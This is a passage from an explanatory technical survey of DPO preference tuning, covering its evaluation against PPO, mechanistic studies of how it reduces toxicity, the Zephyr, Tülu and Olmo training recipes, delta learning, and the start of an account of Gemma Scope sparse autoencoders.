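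The comparison with PPO is weakest in the dialogue test. Rafailov and colleagues downloaded a PPO model that others had trained on the same data, and found no prompt or temperature at which it did better than untuned Pythia-2.8B. As a stand-in for PPO, they had the model write 128 replies to each prompt and kept the one that a learned reward model scored highest. DPO matched this method or did slightly better. Picking the best of 128 is a demanding baseline, but it isn't PPO, so among the tests on real human preferences, only summarisation compares DPO directly with a PPO model that worked.

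### GPT-4 as the judge

The win rates also depend on GPT-4's judgement. Rafailov and colleagues wrote two prompts for judging summaries. The simple one asked which summary better covered the most important points, but it led GPT-4 to favour long and repetitive summaries more than people did. The second prompt, which they used for the main results, also asked for conciseness.

To check GPT-4 against people, they recruited 25 volunteers, mostly Stanford students in technical subjects, and left out one who answered late. Each volunteer compared 25 pairs of summaries. One summary in each pair came from PPO at a temperature of 0, its best setting. The table shows how often each judge preferred the other summary:

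| Other summary | GPT-4, simple prompt | GPT-4, concise prompt | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, temperature 0.25 | 47% | 54% | 58% |
| Supervised tuning only, temperature 0.25 | 27% | 32% | 43% |
| PPO, temperature 1 | 13% | 12% | 17% |

All three judges put the methods in the same order. But GPT-4 preferred PPO to DPO with one prompt and DPO to PPO with the other, so a small change in the judge's instructions changed which method won. The volunteers' 58% comes from 272 judgements and has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points either way, or somewhat more because two people judged most of the pairs. It supports a modest advantage for DPO in this task. Two people agreed with each other on 65% of these pairs, about as often as GPT-4 agreed with a person. These agreement rates reflect how similar the summaries were as much as how reliable GPT-4 was.

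There was no such human check for dialogue, and one of Rafailov and colleagues' examples shows why it would have been useful. A user asks what 7 plus 2 is. The human-preferred reply in the dataset is "11", which is wrong. The DPO model correctly answers nine, but then rambles on about an invented "arithmetic-prefix method". GPT-4, acting as the judge, wrongly chose "11" as the accurate answer.

Wordiness may be a more general problem. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) cites analyses in which DPO exploited answer length and incorrect labels distorted the result. GPT-4 also seemed to favour longer answers from the instruction-tuned LLaMA models, so length may account for part of a win rate.

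Rafailov and colleagues left open whether DPO would work on models much larger than 6 billion parameters. Developers have since used it on larger models and compared it with PPO more thoroughly. It remains in use; *Jais 2* (2026) describes a family of Arabic-centred open models tuned with DPO on more than 200,000 preference pairs.

### Toxic vectors in GPT-2 medium

The tests show that DPO changes a model's output, but they don't show what changes inside the model. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) looked for the internal change in GPT-2 medium, a 24-layer model. They used DPO to make the model write fewer insults and obscenities, then compared its weights and activations before and after.

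Their analysis concerns the MLPs, which the study of the name circuit had left out. Each MLP in GPT-2 medium has 4,096 neurons. A neuron has a key vector k, which determines what it responds to, and a value vector v, which it adds to the residual stream. (These are separate from the keys and values of attention heads.) The output of an MLP is

MLP(x) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + m₄₀₉₆v₄₀₉₆, with mᵢ = f(x · kᵢ)

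where x is the vector that comes in and f is a fixed function. The number mᵢ is the neuron's activation. If the incoming vector matches the key well, mᵢ is large and the neuron writes a lot of its value vector.

Lee and colleagues located the neurons that promote toxic language in two steps. They first trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's last-layer activations, to recognise toxic comments in a dataset of about 560,000 labelled online comments. The probe correctly classified 94% of the comments held out from training. It is a vector whose direction in the residual stream corresponds to toxicity. The researchers then picked the 128 value vectors that pointed most closely in this direction.

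Multiplying a value vector by the token embeddings shows which tokens it makes more probable. Many of the 128 had a recognisable theme. One promoted words such as "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant", another "disgrace", "shameful" and "coward", and several promoted obscenities. To test whether these directions affect the output, Lee and colleagues subtracted them from the last layer while the model continued 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke extremely toxic text. An automated detector scored the results from 0 to 1:

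| Change to the model | Toxicity |
|---|---|
| None | 0.453 |
| Subtract one toxic value vector | 0.305 |
| Subtract the probe | 0.245 |
| DPO | 0.208 |

The DPO training data consisted of 24,576 pairs of continuations to sentences from Wikipedia. The better continuation in each pair was GPT-2's ordinary output. The worse one came from GPT-2 with its activations pushed towards toxicity during generation, using the toxicity probe as a guide. Training converged after about 6,000 pairs. In one example, the most probable next word after the prompt "Holy" was an expletive before DPO and "cow" afterwards.

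### What DPO changed

After DPO, the value vectors that promote obscenities were still in the model and pointed in almost the same direction as before. Every weight matrix and vector in the tuned model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original, where 1 means the same direction.

The toxic neurons' activations had dropped, however. For a given prompt, tuning had slightly shifted the residual stream that reached a toxic neuron, so it matched the neuron's key less well and the neuron wrote less. The shift was in much the same direction for all the prompts. Lee and colleagues call it an offset that takes the model around the regions that trigger toxic neurons. When they reactivated these neurons, toxicity returned to its original level, confirming that the model could still produce toxic text.

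The offset came from tiny changes to many value vectors in the earlier layers, and most of these vectors had moved in the opposite direction to the offset. The directions were opposite because, in GPT-2, the function f gives inactive neurons a small negative activation instead of zero, and most neurons are inactive on any given word. If a neuron's activation is −0.1 and its value vector moves by d, the residual stream moves by −0.1 × d. Thousands of these tiny contributions add up to the offset.

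Lee and colleagues suggest that DPO makes only small changes, spread across the model, because of the penalty for diverging from the reference model. Short training at a low learning rate would also keep the weights close to their starting values, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

Lee and colleagues also generated the worse answers with the same probe they had used to find the toxic neurons. DPO therefore trained the model away from text made by pushing it along the probe's direction, which may have made the effect on those neurons easier to see than it would be with pairs labelled by people.

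### How much the toxic neurons explain

The drop in toxic neurons' activations after DPO may not be what makes the text less toxic. Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, tested this with activation patching in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024). They used the same DPO data on GPT-2 medium and three newer open-weight models. In the untuned model, they set the activations of the 256 most toxic neurons to their average values after DPO and changed nothing else. If these neurons were the main cause, toxicity should have fallen nearly as far as it does under DPO.

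| Model | Untuned | 256 toxic neurons patched | DPO | Share of DPO's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.210 | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.241 | 3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.245 | 2% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.191 | 16% |

The scores come from a different detector than the earlier ones, so the two tables are not comparable. Toxic neurons accounted for a noticeable share of the effect in GPT-2 medium, the model Lee and colleagues had based their account on, and almost none in Llama and Gemma. Patching in averages may understate their role a little, because a fixed value can't reproduce a change that occurs only on certain words. But the same procedure gave large effects for other neurons, so this limitation is unlikely to explain most of the gap.

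Yang and colleagues found that DPO slightly changes the activations of nearly all MLP neurons. After training, between 52% and 58% of them contribute less to the toxicity direction and the rest contribute more. These changes mostly cancel out, leaving a net reduction in toxicity.

They sorted the neurons that contribute less to toxicity after DPO into four groups, according to whether the value vector points towards toxicity or away from it, and whether the activation was positive or negative before DPO. A neuron's contribution falls when its activation falls if its value vector points towards toxicity, and when its activation rises if the vector points away. Lee and colleagues had looked only at neurons with toxic value vectors and positive activations, which make up 7% of the neurons in these four groups in GPT-2 medium and 25 to 30% in the newer models.

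Patching all four groups at once reduced toxicity to 0.139 in GPT-2 medium and 0.138 in Mistral, well below the levels DPO reached. Toxicity was 0.278 in Llama and 0.260 in Gemma, slightly above DPO's levels. Yang and colleagues conclude that the four groups together reproduce what DPO does.

The experiment is strong evidence that the effect is spread across the MLPs, but weaker evidence that the groups are meaningful units. Every neuron falls into one of the four combinations of direction and sign, so the groups contain all the neurons whose contribution to toxicity fell. In GPT-2 medium, that is about 57,500 neurons, more than half of those in the MLPs. Patching only these neurons should reduce toxicity a great deal. It can reduce toxicity more than DPO does because it leaves out the neurons whose contribution rose.

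A second experiment tests the account more independently because it uses nothing from the tuned model. Yang and colleagues took the untuned models, selected the 55% of neurons most closely aligned with the probe in either direction, and changed their activations by 1%, downwards or upwards depending on the group. Toxicity fell to DPO's level in Llama and below it in the other three models. The edits also reduced language quality somewhat. The models' continuations of Wikipedia sentences overlapped with the real text 5 to 13% less than before, while DPO hardly changed the overlap. Many small, coordinated changes are therefore enough to make a model less toxic, but this doesn't prove that DPO works in exactly this way.

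Both studies found that DPO barely changes the weights, that the change is spread over many neurons and that the model keeps its ability to write toxic text. *Direct Hidden-State Alignment* (2026) still cites Lee and colleagues for the finding that DPO can bypass abilities from pretraining. The two studies differ on why the output improves. In the earlier account, the offset matters because it switches off a few toxic neurons. The later results suggest that most of the benefit comes from the many small changes, which add up in the residual stream and lower the scores of toxic words without having to act through the toxic neurons.

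Yang and colleagues also describe a problem with measuring toxicity along a single direction. When they used three directions for GPT-2 medium, each tied to different toxic words, most value vectors no longer fitted into one group, because the same neuron could reduce toxicity along one direction and increase it along another. *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026) also found several distinct toxic directions in GPT-2 that recur across its layers. The division into four groups may therefore be partly a product of using one probe. The finding that many neurons contribute doesn't depend on the grouping, since the patching experiments measure toxicity in the text itself.

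### Beyond toxicity

Toxicity is an unusually convenient case because the worse answers share a vocabulary. A model's preference between two possible next tokens depends on a single direction in its final vector, the difference between the two tokens' rows in the last matrix. *MetaSteer* (2026), which describes DPO in these terms, notes that this direction varies with the pair of tokens, so a whole dataset need not share one direction. A common direction is plausible when thousands of rejected answers contain the same few swear words, but much less so when some pairs differ in accuracy, others in tone and others in length.

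In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) applied DPO and five other methods to Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3-3B, using a general dataset of preferences about helpful answers. They trained linear probes on the models' activations to predict which of two answers the dataset marked as better. After DPO, the probes did worse than before on the Llama and Qwen models, but not consistently on SmolLM. Two of the other methods made the preferred answers easier to identify.

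A lower probe score doesn't mean a worse model. On a standard conversation test scored by an AI judge, DPO raised the Llama model's average from 6.33 to 6.45 out of 10 and the Qwen model's from 7.35 to 7.39. A probe can detect information without showing whether the model uses it. The results also provide little evidence about the MLP changes that Lee and Yang measured, because Sinha and colleagues trained only LoRA additions to the attention matrices, on models that their developers had already tuned to follow instructions. They do suggest that a description of DPO's internal effect in one model may not hold for another.

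Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, asked what a model learns from general preference data. They kept the model's weights fixed and trained a small adapter that could only turn the features of a sparse autoencoder up or down. The adapter improved on the preference objective mainly through features for style and formatting, and relied much less on features related to honesty. DPO usually changes the weights themselves, so ordinary tuning may distribute the change differently. Still, the result fits GPT-4's tendency to favour long summaries in the original tests. If the preferred answers in a dataset tend to be better presented as well as better in substance, a model can lower its loss by learning the presentation.

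## From Zephyr to Olmo 3: preference tuning as an open recipe

Rafailov and colleagues published DPO in May 2023, but it spread only that autumn. In *Lecture 6* of his course on RLHF, Nathan Lambert recalls that many groups were still struggling to reproduce RLHF with open tools, and that most open chatbots had received only instruction tuning. He dates the change to Zephyr and Tülu 2, two models from that autumn that he helped build.

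Developers needed a strong base model, usable preference data and the right learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. They lacked the first two in May, because the papers on Mistral 7B and the preference dataset UltraFeedback didn't appear until October. The learning rate was easy to get wrong because Zephyr and Tülu 2 used an unfamiliar value, 5 × 10⁻⁷. In the Interconnects newsletter post *RLHF progress*, Lambert notes that this confuses many practitioners, who generally start from 3 × 10⁻⁴, which is 600 times as high.

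Rafailov and colleagues' default learning rate was 10⁻⁶, twice Zephyr's, so a group that copied their settings would have come close to Zephyr's rate. Lambert's explanation is a participant's judgement and does not separate the effects of the three factors.

### How Hugging Face trained Zephyr

Hugging Face, the company behind the model-sharing site, built Zephyr-7B without any human annotation. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, describe three steps:

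1. They tuned Mistral 7B on UltraChat, a set of 1.47 million dialogues written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. After a first attempt with all of it, the model made capitalisation errors and opened answers with phrases such as "I don't have personal experiences", even when the question was how to clean a car. They corrected the capitals, filtered out unhelpful answers and kept about 200,000 dialogues.
2. They took preference pairs from UltraFeedback, which has 64,000 prompts with four answers each, written by different models. GPT-4 had rated every answer on criteria such as honesty and helpfulness. The answer with the highest average became the preferred one, and a random choice from the other three became the rejected one. Always taking the worst answer would have made the pairs easier to tell apart and less varied.
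3. They ran DPO on these pairs three times over, with a β of 0.1 and batches of 32 pairs.

A training run typically took two to four hours on 16 A100 processors, or at most 64 processor-hours.

The main test was MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 rates answers to 160 questions from 1 to 10. Zephyr scored 7.34. Llama 2 Chat 70B, previously the best open-weight RLHF model on this test, scored 6.86, although it has ten times as many parameters and Meta had tuned it on a large amount of human feedback. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of text-davinci-003, Llama 2 Chat was slightly ahead.

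The Tülu 2 team at Ai2 soon put both models through a wider set of tests. In the table below, the MT-Bench scores for Zephyr and Llama come from Tunstall and colleagues and the other figures from Ivison and colleagues:

| Test | Zephyr 7B | Llama 2 Chat 70B | GPT-3.5 Turbo, early version |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, out of 10 | 7.34 | 6.86 | 7.94 |
| AlpacaEval, % of wins | 86.3 | 94.5 | 83.6 |
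| Knowledge (MMLU) | 58.6 | 60.9 | 67.9 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 28.0 | 59.0 | 76.0 |
| Coding, solved within ten attempts | 54.3 | 52.1 | 88.4 |
| Toxic answers to hateful prompts, % | 64.0 | 0.0 | 27.7 |

Zephyr solved less than half as many mathematics problems as the larger Llama model. In coding, it performed about as well as Llama but far worse than OpenAI's model. The last row reflects Tunstall and colleagues' decision to tune Zephyr for helpfulness and leave safety to later work. When they asked it for a scam text message, it wrote one and added a disclaimer.

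### Imitating the best answers and comparing them

To find out what each step contributed, Tunstall and colleagues trained Mistral 7B in four ways, with one pass through each dataset:

| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 4.76 | 30.8% |
| Instruction tuning only | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| Instruction tuning, then more of it on UltraFeedback's preferred answers | 6.19 | 78.5% |
| Instruction tuning, then DPO on UltraFeedback | 7.00 | 86.1% |

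Without instruction tuning, the model did not learn the format of a conversation. It answered a question and then repeatedly printed the markers that separate speakers.

The models in the last two rows were trained on the same preferred answers. Training to imitate these answers lowered both scores, while training to prefer them to worse answers raised the MT-Bench score. DPO's AlpacaEval gain over instruction tuning alone was 0.4 points, well within the margin of error, although Tunstall and colleagues describe a large increase on both tests. Only the final model, trained for three passes over the pairs, clearly improved on AlpacaEval, reaching 90.6%.

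After the first pass, the model already ranked nearly all the training pairs correctly, which usually means further training will do harm. Yet the best MT-Bench score came after three passes. Lambert cautions in the same newsletter post that many people consider MT-Bench differences of this size noise.

### GPT-4 as teacher and examiner

GPT-4 rated the answers in UltraFeedback, and it also graded responses on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval. A model trained on UltraFeedback can therefore score higher on these benchmarks by matching GPT-4's ratings, whether or not its answers become more useful. Interconnects calls this a form of contamination that is hard to measure. Tunstall and colleagues note that GPT-4 is known to favour models trained on its own outputs, and to favour wordy answers even when they may be wrong.

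Length is the easier bias to check. On AlpacaEval, Zephyr's answers were almost twice as long as those of the 7B version of Tülu 2 with DPO. Zephyr won 86.3% of its comparisons and Tülu won 85.1%. If GPT-4 scores longer answers higher, Tülu's shorter answers may well have been better.

Tunstall and colleagues chose one of Zephyr's sample dialogues to show the model's strength in mathematics, but it also shows how a fluent answer can hide an error. In the dialogue, a start-up spends $8,000 in its first year and half as much in its second. Asked for the two-year total, the instruction-tuned model gave $16,000 and the DPO model correctly gave $12,000. When spending halved again in the third year, the DPO model calculated that year's spending as $2,000 but gave the three-year total as $12,000 instead of $14,000.

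UltraFeedback was also contaminated with test data. Ivison and colleagues found that it included prompts from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, so they left that test out when comparing models trained on the dataset. Ai2 later released a cleaned version of UltraFeedback.

The scores still have some value, since Tunstall and colleagues note that both benchmarks correlate closely with people's ratings. But a higher score on a test graded by GPT-4 is weak evidence that a model is better at mathematics or knows more. Tests with fixed answers measure this more directly.

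### Tülu 2 and the first large run

Zephyr left open whether DPO would work on much larger models. Ivison and colleagues answered this a few weeks later. They tuned Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on 326,154 instruction examples, then applied DPO with UltraFeedback and Zephyr's settings. The 70B run took about seven days on 512 cores of Google's TPUv3 AI processors. According to Interconnects, it was the team's first 70B run to converge, and its settings were copied directly from a model a tenth of the size.

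DPO raised the 70B model's AlpacaEval score from 86.6% to 95.1% and its MT-Bench score from 7.49 to 7.89, but its average over seven tests fell from 73.8 to 72.1. Most of the loss came from questions in languages other than English, where its score fell from 53.6 to 35.8. Ivison and colleagues suspect that the mostly English training data made other languages less familiar to the model, and suggest adding multilingual examples.

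Without the multilingual test, the average loss becomes a gain of about one point, but that gain comes entirely from AlpacaEval. The model lost about half a point on average across the other five tests, which cover knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, coding and toxicity. At both 7 billion and 70 billion parameters, DPO with UltraFeedback mainly improved scores on tests judged by GPT-4.

### Data against algorithm

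These successes started an argument over whether reinforcement learning was needed. Lambert's *Do we need RL for RLHF?*, published on Interconnects in December 2023, reviews the early evidence and finds none of it conclusive. Nvidia, for example, had found PPO slightly better than DPO, but had used a DPO learning rate 18 times Zephyr's. Lambert credited the progress of Zephyr and Tülu 2 to data and settings rather than to the optimiser.

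Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, tested this by changing one part at a time. They started every run from the instruction-tuned Tülu 2 13B and measured the results on 11 benchmarks in six categories. First they applied DPO with 14 sets of preference data, counting UltraFeedback twice because they scored it in two ways. Then they compared DPO with PPO on five of the datasets, using the same labelled pairs for both. The averages allow a rough division of credit:

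| Training after instruction tuning | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 56.8 |
| DPO, median of the 14 datasets | 57.2 |
| DPO, UltraFeedback with GPT-4's overall scores | 60.3 |
| DPO, UltraFeedback with averaged scores for each criterion | 61.0 |
| PPO, same data, 13B reward model | 62.2 |
| PPO, same data, 70B reward model | 62.8 |

Replacing a middling dataset with the best one added 3.8 points. Replacing DPO with PPO added 1.2 points on the best dataset and an average of 0.7 across the five datasets. The larger reward model added another 0.6, mostly by improving mathematics scores. Changing how GPT-4's scores for the same answers were combined also made a difference of 0.7 points, the same as PPO's average advantage.

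Bad data could also undo earlier training. Training on votes that volunteers cast in 2024 on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, lowered the average score to 51.5. The safety score dropped from 91.8 to 58.1, perhaps because these volunteers tend to prefer more toxic answers. Careful labelling mattered more than quantity. HelpSteer, which has 9,270 examples rated separately on several criteria, did about as well as Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which has 158,530 examples.

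PPO was ahead on all five datasets, which would rarely happen by chance if the methods were equally good, although the gap on Anthropic's data was only 0.1. The average combines PPO's gains in coding (2.9 points), safety (2.3) and reasoning (1.3) with a loss in truthfulness (2.5). Models trained with PPO were much more likely to write out their reasoning on mathematics problems, which may explain part of the gain.

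Knowledge hardly changed with any dataset or algorithm. This matches what Zhou and colleagues inferred from LIMA about instruction tuning, though a recall test does not measure other skills, which may have improved.

The comparison covers one model size and one generation of base model, and its scores don't account for computation. PPO takes more computation than DPO, and a group with little computing power might do better to spend its time on the data. Lambert cites two other studies that also found DPO slightly worse than PPO in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of his book on RLHF.

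### Tülu 3 and its expensive pairs

Ai2 kept DPO for its next recipe. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, built on Llama 3.1. Ai2 trained each with instruction tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and released a checkpoint after every stage.

The preference data followed the pattern of UltraFeedback on a larger scale. As Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) summarise in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Ai2 collected about 271,000 prompts, had strong models such as Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B answer them, and had GPT-4o score the answers. The highest-scoring answer became the preferred one and a lower-scoring answer the rejected one. Some answers came from the model being tuned, which, as Lambert explains, helps DPO adjust the probabilities of text that the model tends to write.

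This DPO stage raised the 8B model's average on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.0. Scoring with GPT-4o cost about $10,000. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* applied the recipe to OLMo 2, with separate DPO data for each of the three model sizes.

Anyone could download the pairs, but making new ones still took models much larger than the student and a closed model as judge.

### Delta learning

Geng and colleagues asked whether the preferred answers need to be good. Their delta learning hypothesis is that a model trained with DPO can learn from the difference in quality between two answers, even if it could already write something as good as the better one.

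All answers by models about as strong as Llama 3.2 3B Instruct or stronger were first removed from UltraFeedback. Training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to imitate the preferred answers in the remaining data lowered its average on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1. Training it with DPO on the same pairs instead raised the average from 63.9 to 64.5.

A second experiment made the difference countable. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct wrote an average of 5.9 bold headings per answer. Geng and colleagues trained it on answers with two or three headings:

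| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| Imitate answers with three | 4.4 |
| DPO, three preferred to two | 81.1 |
| DPO, two preferred to three | 1.1 |
| DPO, three preferred to three | 6.1 |

No answer in the data had more headings than the model already wrote, but after DPO on pairs that favored three headings over two, it turned nearly every word into a heading. The model learned from the pairs to add headings, not to match the number in the preferred answers. This supports the hypothesis and also shows how DPO can magnify a superficial difference such as length.

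The main test used Tülu 3's prompts and its instruction-tuned 8B model, but replaced the expensive preference pairs with answers from two small models of the same family. The larger model's answer always counted as better, without a judge.

| Pairs used for DPO | Average of the model that wrote the preferred answers | Student after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 57.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
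| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3's own data | Several models, most much stronger | 63.0 |

The best preference pairs from small models matched Tülu 3's data. Generating the preferred answers took about 6% of the original computation, and the answers no longer needed scoring. When GPT-4o judged the Qwen 3B and 1.5B answers, it preferred the larger model's answer 80.5% of the time, and training on GPT-4o's labels gave a score of 62.9. The small-model pairs also worked on OLMo 2 7B, which scored 55.0 with them and 54.8 with Ai2's own data.

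The label "weak" can mislead here, because Qwen2.5 3B was about as good as the student on average and much better at competition mathematics, where it solved 63.1% of problems and the student 31.2%. DPO raised the student's score to 42.6%, but in this subject it was learning from a stronger model. School mathematics is a clearer case because Llama 3.2 3B scored 75.7%, slightly below the student's 76.0%, and DPO on the Llama pairs still raised the student's score to 81.5%. Supervised training on the 3B model's answers instead lowered the student's score to 70.3%, according to Geng and Lambert (2026), in *Research in the Wild*.

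### Why a difference can teach more than an example

Geng and colleagues prove a version of the hypothesis for a very simple student that sorts inputs x into two classes. Its parameters are a vector θ, and it gives class 1 a probability of σ(θ · x). A perfect classifier has the parameters θ\*. Two imperfect teachers with parameters θ₁ and θ₂ label every input, and training treats the label from the better teacher, θ₁, as the preferred one.

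When the teachers agree, the two labels cancel and the student learns nothing. When they disagree, the student moves towards the better teacher's label. Averaged over normally distributed inputs, it moves in the direction

v = θ₁ / |θ₁| − θ₂ / |θ₂|

The better teacher is more closely aligned with θ\* than the worse one, so v always has a component towards θ\*, even when both teachers are poor. The rest of v comes from the teachers' mistakes. In a space with many dimensions, those mistakes are usually almost at right angles to the student's own, so at first they do little to hinder learning.

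Suppose the student is right 79.5% of the time and the teachers 66.7% and 59.7%, with all their errors orthogonal to each other. Moving the student along v can raise its accuracy to 79.6% at most, and moving it more than about twice the best distance leaves it less accurate than at the start. The proof therefore explains why weak pairs can move a strong student in the right direction, but not why the student would gain six points on real benchmarks.

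Geng and colleagues measured how large the difference needs to be for real models. They formed all 21 pairs of seven Qwen2.5 models, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and had GPT-4o grade the answers from 1 to 5. The student's results improved as the average gap in grades grew to about 0.55, then levelled off. Once the preferred answers were as good as the student's own, making them better hardly helped.

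Training on two of the 21 sets, which paired preferred answers from the 72B model with rejected answers from the 32B or 14B model, made the student worse. The probabilities of both answers fell during training, which the DPO loss allows as long as the rejected answer's probability falls further. Geng and colleagues suggest that this is especially harmful when both answers are far better than the student's own, because the student then learns to avoid good text. A difference in quality is therefore not always enough to make a pair useful, and they leave open what else is needed.

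### Preference tuning in Olmo 3

Ai2 used a modified form of delta learning in Olmo 3. Lambert writes that a typical pair preferred an answer from Qwen3 32B to one from Qwen3 0.6B. The gap between the two models is very wide, but the preferred answers come from a strong model, so Olmo 3's results cannot show that weak preferred answers suffice at full scale.

Geng and Lambert write that Ai2 also changed how it built pairs from the answers a judge scores. Ai2 deliberately added weak models to the pool and used the worst answer as the rejected one, whereas Zephyr's developers had chosen not to do this every time. Geng and Lambert note that Hugging Face ended up using a similar method for SmolLM3, a small open model.

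The model had several problems that the research paper had not addressed. It sometimes introduced itself as ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen. It also did better on tests for made-up facts, but the team thought it was making up more of them. Geng and Lambert attribute this mismatch to a bias in answer length.

Because DPO came after instruction tuning, it was also harder to choose between instruction-tuned versions. One version scored lower than another before DPO but far higher afterward, so choosing the version with the best score before DPO would have led to a worse final model. Studying preference tuning alone, from a fixed starting model, would not reveal this.

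Ettinger and colleagues report that the finished Olmo 3 Think 32B came close to Qwen 3 32B on reasoning tests after training on a sixth as many tokens. That comparison covers the whole training process, so it does not show how much DPO contributed.

### DPO beside reinforcement learning in 2026

Developers of open models still use DPO, usually as one stage among several. Lambert lists four examples from the second half of 2025. Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 apply DPO to reasoning traces, the long working-out a model writes before its answer. Liquid AI's LFM2 uses a version that corrects for answer length, followed by reinforcement learning. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 combines DPO with a related loss in a single stage, on answers scored by a reward model. Jais 2, from 2026, also uses DPO.

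Researchers have proposed many variants of the DPO loss. SimPO, for instance, drops the reference model and divides an answer's log-probability by its length, so that a long answer has no built-in advantage. Ivison and colleagues report that comparisons up to mid-2024 found the variants performed similarly. Geng and colleagues also got delta learning to work with SimPO, so the effect does not depend on DPO's exact formula.

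Lambert thinks DPO produces a solid model but not the best one, partly because it learns from a fixed set of answers. He argues that most laboratories now have the engineers to run methods that can produce better models. In his book chapter, he expects DPO to stay behind these methods because reasoning models rely mainly on reinforcement learning and their developers will keep improving the tools for it. He thinks DPO works best in recipes like Olmo's, which mix training data from many teacher models, and may add less in a cleaner recipe.

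He offers these views as hypotheses, and most of the controlled evidence on the size of the gap still comes from 2024 experiments on models far weaker than today's. An average deficit of 0.7 points would matter little to a university group that can make its pairs with two small open-weight models and finish training in hours. A company competing for the highest score has reason to spend more on PPO, particularly for coding, where its advantage was largest.

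## Gemma Scope: sparse autoencoders for an open model

Bhalla and colleagues used sparse autoencoder features to predict what a model would learn from preference data, and Ferrao and colleagues used them to see what a model had learned from such data. Training autoencoders for every layer of a model takes far more compute than a typical DPO run. In August 2024, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a large set of autoencoders for its open-weight Gemma 2 models, so that other groups would not have to train their own.

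### More concepts than dimensions

Sawant and Krejčí explain in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) that one neuron may respond to a mixture of seemingly unrelated concepts. This makes language models much harder to understand than they would be if each neuron responded to a single concept.

The usual explanation for mixed neurons is superposition. An n-dimensional space can hold only n directions at right angles to each other, but many more that are nearly at right angles. A model can therefore represent each concept with its own direction, with some interference between concepts. The interference stays small if few concepts are present at once, which is true of most text. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) calls superposition a hypothesised cause, and nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to test this hypothesis against.

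A sparse autoencoder is meant to recover the directions from the activations without labels. Barez and colleagues trace the method to decades of earlier work on sparse coding. Two groups introduced it for language models within weeks of each other in 2023. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues worked with Pythia, and Anthropic worked with a small model of its own. In *Gemma Scope* (2024), Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues credit both groups for the initial work.

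### How a sparse autoencoder works

Let x be an activation vector with n numbers. The encoder turns it into a longer vector f with one number for each feature, and the decoder turns f back into an approximation of x:

f = JumpReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

Each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature, and f gives the amount of each feature in the mixture. The JumpReLU function keeps a number that is above a threshold and sets it to zero otherwise. Training learns a separate threshold for each feature, along with the weights. The loss for one activation is

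L = |x − x̂|² + λ × (number of active features)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, and a larger λ means fewer active features but a worse reconstruction.

A toy example with two dimensions and three features shows why the threshold helps. The feature directions are (1, 0) for "Texas", (0.28, 0.96) for "cooking" and (−0.8, −0.6) for "French". The activation is (2.0, 0.1), which is mostly Texas with a little noise. The encoder takes the dot product of the activation with each direction, giving scores of 2.0, 0.66 and −1.66. With all thresholds at 1, only "Texas" is active. The reconstruction is (2.0, 0), the squared error is 0.01 and, with λ at 0.05, the loss is 0.06.

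Without the thresholds, "cooking" would also be active, because its direction overlaps with the "Texas" direction. The reconstruction would be (2.18, 0.63), with a squared error of 0.31. A real model has thousands of such overlaps. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 numbers at each position of its residual stream, but the smallest Gemma Scope autoencoder has 16,384 features.

The first sparse autoencoders kept every positive activation and penalised their total size (an L1 penalty) instead of their number. This penalty also reduces the strength of features that belong in the mixture. JumpReLU largely separates choosing the active features from estimating their strength. But the number of active features changes only in jumps, so it has no useful gradient for the thresholds, and training has to use an approximate one. Lieberum and colleagues chose JumpReLU because it gave slightly better reconstructions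 than the alternatives at the same sparsity.

### Labelling a feature and testing the label

Training produces directions without names. To name one, a researcher looks at the passages in which the feature is most active. With millions of features, another language model usually does this. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, describe a standard procedure:

1. Show the labelling model passages in which the feature is strongly, moderately and not at all active, and ask what kind of text activates it.
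2. Give the model this description with a new set of passages, and ask it to estimate how active the feature is in each.
3. Score the description by how well the estimates match the true ranking.

An average interpretability score over all features can mislead, because most features are rarely active. Smith and colleagues imagine an autoencoder in which nearly every feature represents one particular pair of words, while a small group of uninterpretable features carries all the important information. This autoencoder would have an excellent average score. They recommend weighting each feature's score by how often the feature is active.

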